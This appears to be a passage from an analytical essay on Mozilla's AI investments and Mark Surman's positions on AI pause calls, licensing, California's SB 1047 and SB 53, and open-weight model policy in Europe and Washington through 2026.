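Mozilla has funded alternatives since 2022, when it committed an initial $35 million to Mozilla Ventures. Early investments included Lelapa AI, a South African company working on conversational AI in African languages, and Secure AI Labs, which connects patient communities with health researchers while protecting privacy. By early 2026 the fund had backed more than 55 companies, Miciano reports, and was seeking more capital, according to Storyboard18. Spread evenly, the initial commitment would come to about $640,000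 per company. These investments may well serve people whom the big companies neglect, but counting them doesn't show whether power over AI has spread.

Mozilla.ai followed in March 2023 with $30 million. It planned to build tools to make generative AI safer and more transparent, as well as recommendation systems that don't misinform people. By November 2025, Surman was citing llamafile and a set of open-source tools for building and testing AI agents as examples of its work. These fit the fourth step of his argument quite well, since they are building blocks for other developers. It is less clear that they act as a check on the largest companies, since those developers may still use the companies' models.

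Mozilla can't match those companies' spending. eWeek's *Mozilla’s $1.4B AI Rebel Alliance Strategy* describes a plan to use about $1.4 billion in reserves to support AI projects, and OpenAI alone had raised more than forty times as much. Surman's answer is to bring together many small organizations in what he calls a "rebel alliance."

He has also looked to governments for money. In August 2024 he told Hendrix that AI needed an equivalent of public broadcasting or public highways, and a month later Mozilla released its Public AI paper. *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024), the post that introduced the paper, lists Surman as an author and calls for a parallel set of AI resources that can run without commercial incentives, for uses such as detecting illegal mining or matching cancer patients to clinical trials. By then, nonprofit labs had put nearly $1 billion into open-source AI,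 compared with hundreds of billions of private dollars.

Public AI addresses the cost of computing more directly than anything Mozilla could fund itself. But a government that pays for the computers can also decide who uses them, so after the Mythos suspension a middle power might want its public AI to run on computers in its own country.

"Rewiring Mozilla" turned the argument into a plan for the whole group. Its targets include 20 percent yearly growth in non-search revenue and at least three companies with revenue of $25 million or more. The plan covers three years, so it is too early to say whether it has worked. Firefox and Thunderbird remain Mozilla's largest investments.

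The most visible result so far is Mozilla's partnership with Mistral. In September 2026 Mozilla announced that it was adding Mistral Small 4 to a test version of Smart Window, an AI feature in Firefox, for users in the United States and Canada. It also announced that it was extending the test to France. Users can still pick other models. The partnership gives Mistral, a European developer, some of the distribution that open weights alone can't provide, although Firefox has far fewer users than Chrome.

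Surman's part in most of this is well documented. He announced Mozilla.ai with Draief and chaired its board, told Hendrix that expanding into venture investing was part of his job, and wrote "Rewiring Mozilla" himself. He probably influenced the Mistral deal as well. In a November 2025 interview with Axios, *How Mozilla is adapting to the AI age*, he described a coming version of Firefox in which people could choose Mistral or another model. But the 2026 announcement quotes Mozilla Corporation's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, and doesn't mention Surman. There is no good evidence that he shaped the Canadian and European policies he praised in *Fortune*.

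Much of the money for all this has come from Google, which pays Mozilla a share of search revenue. Surman told Hendrix that most of Mozilla's revenue had come from that agreement, and in November 2025 he told Axios that Google was still its biggest source, "a partner and also a competitor." He said Mozilla was also one of Google's biggest critics, and his record supports that. But measures that increase competition, which Mozilla wants, can also threaten its income. In August 2024, a US judge ruled against Google over its dominance of search, raising the possibility of a ban on such payments. A ban might have helped other search engines and badly hurt Mozilla. Surman said it was too soon to discuss remedies.

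The growth target in "Rewiring Mozilla" is partly meant to end Mozilla's dependence on Google. Growth of 20 percent a year would raise Mozilla's revenue from other sources by about 73 percent in three years, but Google may still be its largest source of income.

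## Responses to calls for a pause, licensing and developer liability

Governments could pass laws that make some open models and tools illegal or too risky to release, even if Mozilla funds them. Since 2023, people worried about AI have called for a pause in training the most capable models, for licenses to build or release them, and for laws that hold developers responsible for severe harm. Surman has opposed restrictive licensing and criticized the best-known liability bill, but he seems never to have responded to the calls for a pause.

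### The calls for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023, the same day that Surman and Draief announced Mozilla.ai. The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people signed.

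Supporters of the pause argued that labs were racing to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control, and that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to take that risk. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would agree on safety rules for advanced AI, and outsiders would audit how well the labs followed them. Other AI research could continue.

In 2025 the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, with over 134,000 signatures, went further and called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

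By September 2026, some AI companies also wanted to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. By the end of that day, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei wanted governments to help companies coordinate. He also wanted labs to give independent evaluators the same continuing access as employees, including offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed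 a coordinated slowdown.

Surman does not appear to have replied directly to the letter, the statement or the 2026 calls, but he has discussed regulation in general. In August 2023, five months after the letter, he said it was not too late to regulate AI and that governments should hire people who could help them "get good at regulating" (Tech Brew's *Mozilla Foundation president on regulating Big Tech and AI*). In November 2025 he told Axios that the United States was working out how to regulate AI as it had with cars "over decades." He did not mention a pause in either interview, and his *Fortune* essay came out before the September 2026 calls. These remarks suggest that he expects governments to learn by trial and error, but it is unclear whether he would support a pause.

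A pause need not conflict with openness, because developers would stop training more capable models while everyone else could still download and study the existing ones. Amodei's plan challenges Surman's case more directly, because it would let some outsiders closely examine a closed lab's work without anyone publishing the weights. But an agreement on pace among a few leading companies would let those companies make a very important decision themselves, unless governments had a real say in it.

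### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a careful early case for licensing. Its 24 authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. The paper covers "frontier" models, meaning foundation models capable enough to pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Such abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. Models can also spread quickly.

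A regulator that can only fine companies acts after something has gone wrong. Licensing requires a developer to show beforehand that it meets safety standards, as a drug company does before it sells a drug. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggests that governments might require a license to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop it, because thieves could steal a model before its release and the developer could already be using it internally. The paper cites US rules that require special certificates for experimental aircraft and make most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens register with the government.

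They wanted licensing only for the highest-risk activities and thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also conceded that regulation can increase the power of established companies and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

Licensing had prominent supporters in Washington. *Certified Safe* (2024), a later proposal for approving frontier models, cites support for licensing in Altman's Senate testimony and in a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, also wanted a licensing regime. In testimony that Anderljung and colleagues quote, he said the government should be able to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, which would make the most capable open-weight models illegal.

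### Surman's objection and his alternative

In his November 2023 submission to the Senate, Surman linked to *Frontier AI Regulation* and Altman's testimony. He warned that a restrictive licensing regime would "heavily tilt the odds" against small companies, startups and open-source developers, and make a few dominant companies AI's "gatekeepers."

He did not explain the mechanism in detail, but it could happen in two obvious ways. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over many more customers than a small one. And a regulator that wants to be able to withdraw a license may refuse to approve open weights at all, since withdrawing the license would not bring back copies already downloaded. Startups that now build on open models would then have to rent models from licensed companies.

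The second of these is the more serious problem. Few startups can afford to train a frontier model, so a narrow licensing rule wouldn't apply to most of them, but many more use open models that someone else paid to train. Altman's support is also somewhat suspect, because OpenAI could profit from rules that kept out competitors. That doesn't apply to Matheny or the senators, though, and who would gain from licensing doesn't show whether every model is safe enough to release without permission.

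Surman told the senators that AI needed "binding rules" and that small companies and open-source developers should not be exempt from them. He doubted that regulating the companies that use AI was enough, as in his example of the mental health chatbot.

He set out his alternative the same month with Camille François in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI*. They were responding to President Biden's executive order on AI and to the UK's AI Safety Summit, and they wanted a path between "unbridled optimism" and "existential fear." They proposed three levers:

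- **Regulation** should protect people from harm and hold companies accountable when they cause it. Surman and François wrote that self-regulation "isn't really governance at all." They also rejected licensing, quoting the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who thought it would increase concentration and might make AI's risks worse.
- **Open markets** need governments to enforce competition law and to adopt rules that restrain dominant companies in advance, such as a UK bill on digital markets. Google had already bought DeepMind, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft had invested in Anthropic or OpenAI.
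- **Open source** gives smaller companies the building blocks to compete and lets governments and public interest groups look for bias and security flaws. Surman and François admitted that it was no panacea and that companies could use it to consolidate their power.

The two authors were clearer about what they opposed than about what the law should require of someone about to publish a dangerous model. Surman went a little further in his Senate submission, writing that requiring every project, open or closed, to meet "minimum criteria of responsible release" was different from effectively banning open source because of hypothetical harms.

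That is a reasonable distinction, but it depends on how a government enforces the criteria. Because nobody can recall published weights, someone would have to check an open-weight model before its release. The developer could check its own model, but that would rely on the self-regulation Surman rejects. If the government or an approved auditor checked it, the rule would resemble a license.

### California's SB 1047

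State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, raised the question of what a developer owes the public before anything has gone wrong. Harvard law professor Lessig (2024) argued for the bill in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, explaining that it would initially cover models that cost at least $100 million to train and models fine-tuned at a cost of at least $10 million.

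Developers of these models would have had to adopt and follow safety plans to reduce the risk of "critical harm." This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or more than $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included mass casualties or damage on that scale caused by AI acting with little human oversight. Developers would have had to be able to shut down models they controlled and, eventually, to hire outside auditors. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers.

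On August 8, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener asking for major changes to the bill. EleutherAI is a nonprofit lab that publishes open models. The three signed as organizations, without Surman's name. They supported the bill's goals and praised its plan for CalCompute, a public computing resource, but thought the bill would harm open-source developers.

Mozilla and its co-signers found the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard too vague. Developers had to give reasonable assurance that their models would not cause or enable critical harm, but the bill's only clarification was that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty." They also objected to letting a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, decide which models the law covered after January 1, 2027. They wrote that computing was advancing so fast that startups and universities would soon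 pass the original threshold. They wanted the law to require regular updates, and they wanted regulators to loosen the rules as AI proved not to cause critical harm.

They compared an AI model to a word processor, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They wrote that authorities likewise should not expect developers of general-purpose AI to control what users do.

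As the comparison implies, a developer can't foresee or police every use, and trying to do so could mean spying on users. But the comparison is misleading about this bill. A word processor adds hardly any risk, because a kidnapper could write the same note with a pen, whereas SB 1047 was about models that might enable someone to kill large numbers of people. An AI developer can also test for some dangerous abilities before release, and the bill did not demand a guarantee, as the letter's quotation from it shows.

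A closer comparison would be a company that sells laboratory equipment. People don't expect it to answer for everything its customers do, but if one machine made it much easier to produce a deadly virus, most would want the company to check before selling it to anyone who asked. Surman's view of the chatbot case supports a similar conclusion, since he holds that the lab can usually deal best with faults built into its model, though he was not discussing deliberate misuse.

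Lessig replied to critics that the bill covered very few developers. The price threshold also weakens Mozilla's worry about startups and universities, because some models would have fallen below it as computing got cheaper, as long as the threshold stayed at $100 million.

Surman's criticism was milder than the letter's. In an interview Hendrix published on August 25, Surman said the bill raised "a lot of the right questions" about safety and that "the intent is good." But he found it "really speculative" and thought it could hurt open source, because it asked a community or small group of researchers to predict how people would use their models. He knew about recent amendments, including the $10 million threshold for further training, but said Mozilla had not yet studied them.

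Small groups of researchers rarely have $100 million to train a model, so the bill would have put these duties on few of them. But it could still have hurt them indirectly. If a company such as Meta decided that publishing a model was too legally risky, everyone who built on its models would lose a source of new ones.

How great that risk would have been depends on the bill's final standard. Lessig quotes a later wording that required developers to take "reasonable care," a familiar idea in negligence law, so lawmakers had partly fixed the vagueness. He also stressed, correctly, that developers would not be liable just because someone misused their technology, but they did have to take reasonable care over altered versions of their models too. A court might have asked whether it was reasonable to publish the weights of a very capable model when anyone could cheaply remove its safeguards.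 The bill could therefore have made companies more reluctant to release the weights of their most expensive models, though it would not have banned open-weight models.

When the bill went to Governor Gavin Newsom, Mozilla issued its own statement. Mozilla acknowledged "many positive changes" but still feared that the bill would make AI less safe and concentrate it further in a few large companies. As an example, it cited the power over computing thresholds, which the bill now gave to a Board of Frontier Models. It did not repeat the earlier example of the word processor or the complaint about reasonable assurance.

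Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, but his reasons differed from Mozilla's. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. Mozilla had worried that the law would extend to smaller developers.

In 2025 California passed SB 53, also by Wiener, which relies more on disclosure than SB 1047. Large developers have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't have to give assurance that their models will not cause critical harm. The law avoids some of what Mozilla disliked in SB 1047 and keeps CalCompute, which Mozilla had praised, but this comparison doesn't establish whether Mozilla or Surman supported SB 53.

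### Europe and Washington

Surman and Mozilla seem to have agreed about the European Union's AI Act while legislators were still writing it. Surman wrote a post about openness and the Act for Mozilla's blog, and in *A Third Way on AI* he and François welcomed the EU's attention to open source. He told the US Senate that Mozilla's work on the Act had shown how hard it was to assign responsibility among the companies involved in an AI product. His view of the finished law is less clear. When Axios asked him about AI regulation in Europe and America in November 2025, he said industrial policy would have more impact and did not assess the Act.

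The US Commerce Department was closer to his position. Biden had directed it by executive order to gather views on the risks and benefits of powerful open-weight models, a step Surman and François applauded. In July 2024 the department recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights for the time being, leaving room for restrictions if the evidence changed. Surman responded with an article that, in Hendrix's summary, urged the government to "double down" on openness. In an interview with Hendrix, he also called for more public computing for researchers and small companies.

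By July 2026 Washington was debating restrictions again, partly because of Chinese open models. Anthropic said it opposed a ban on open-weight models, but Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused the company of wanting to ban everything that made such models good. Microsoft's July open letter, which Mozilla signed, had more than 270 signatories by August 3, including Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. The letter lists no individuals, so it is evidence of Mozilla's position but not directly of Surman's.

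The list of signatories also complicates his warning about gatekeepers. In 2023 he expected dominant companies to seek rules that protected them, yet three years later several of the largest were defending open models. They have commercial reasons to do so, since companies that sell chips or cloud computing can profit when customers run open models. A company's position on restrictions is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it is protecting its market or wants to share power.

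Surman was more reserved than Mozilla that summer. In his August post about the openness framework, published by Mozilla, he called open versus closed AI "a live policy debate" and asked where the guardrails should go, but took no position on a ban. The following month, in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*, Krikorian wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it."

Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On December 2, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was still lobbying on the issue.

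For open-weight developers, a government power to block models could be close to the licensing that Surman opposed in 2023. Developers could release a model without approval unless the government blocked it, but the government would have to block an open-weight model before its weights were published. It would need advance notice and time to test the model, and a cautious developer would probably wait for an answer.
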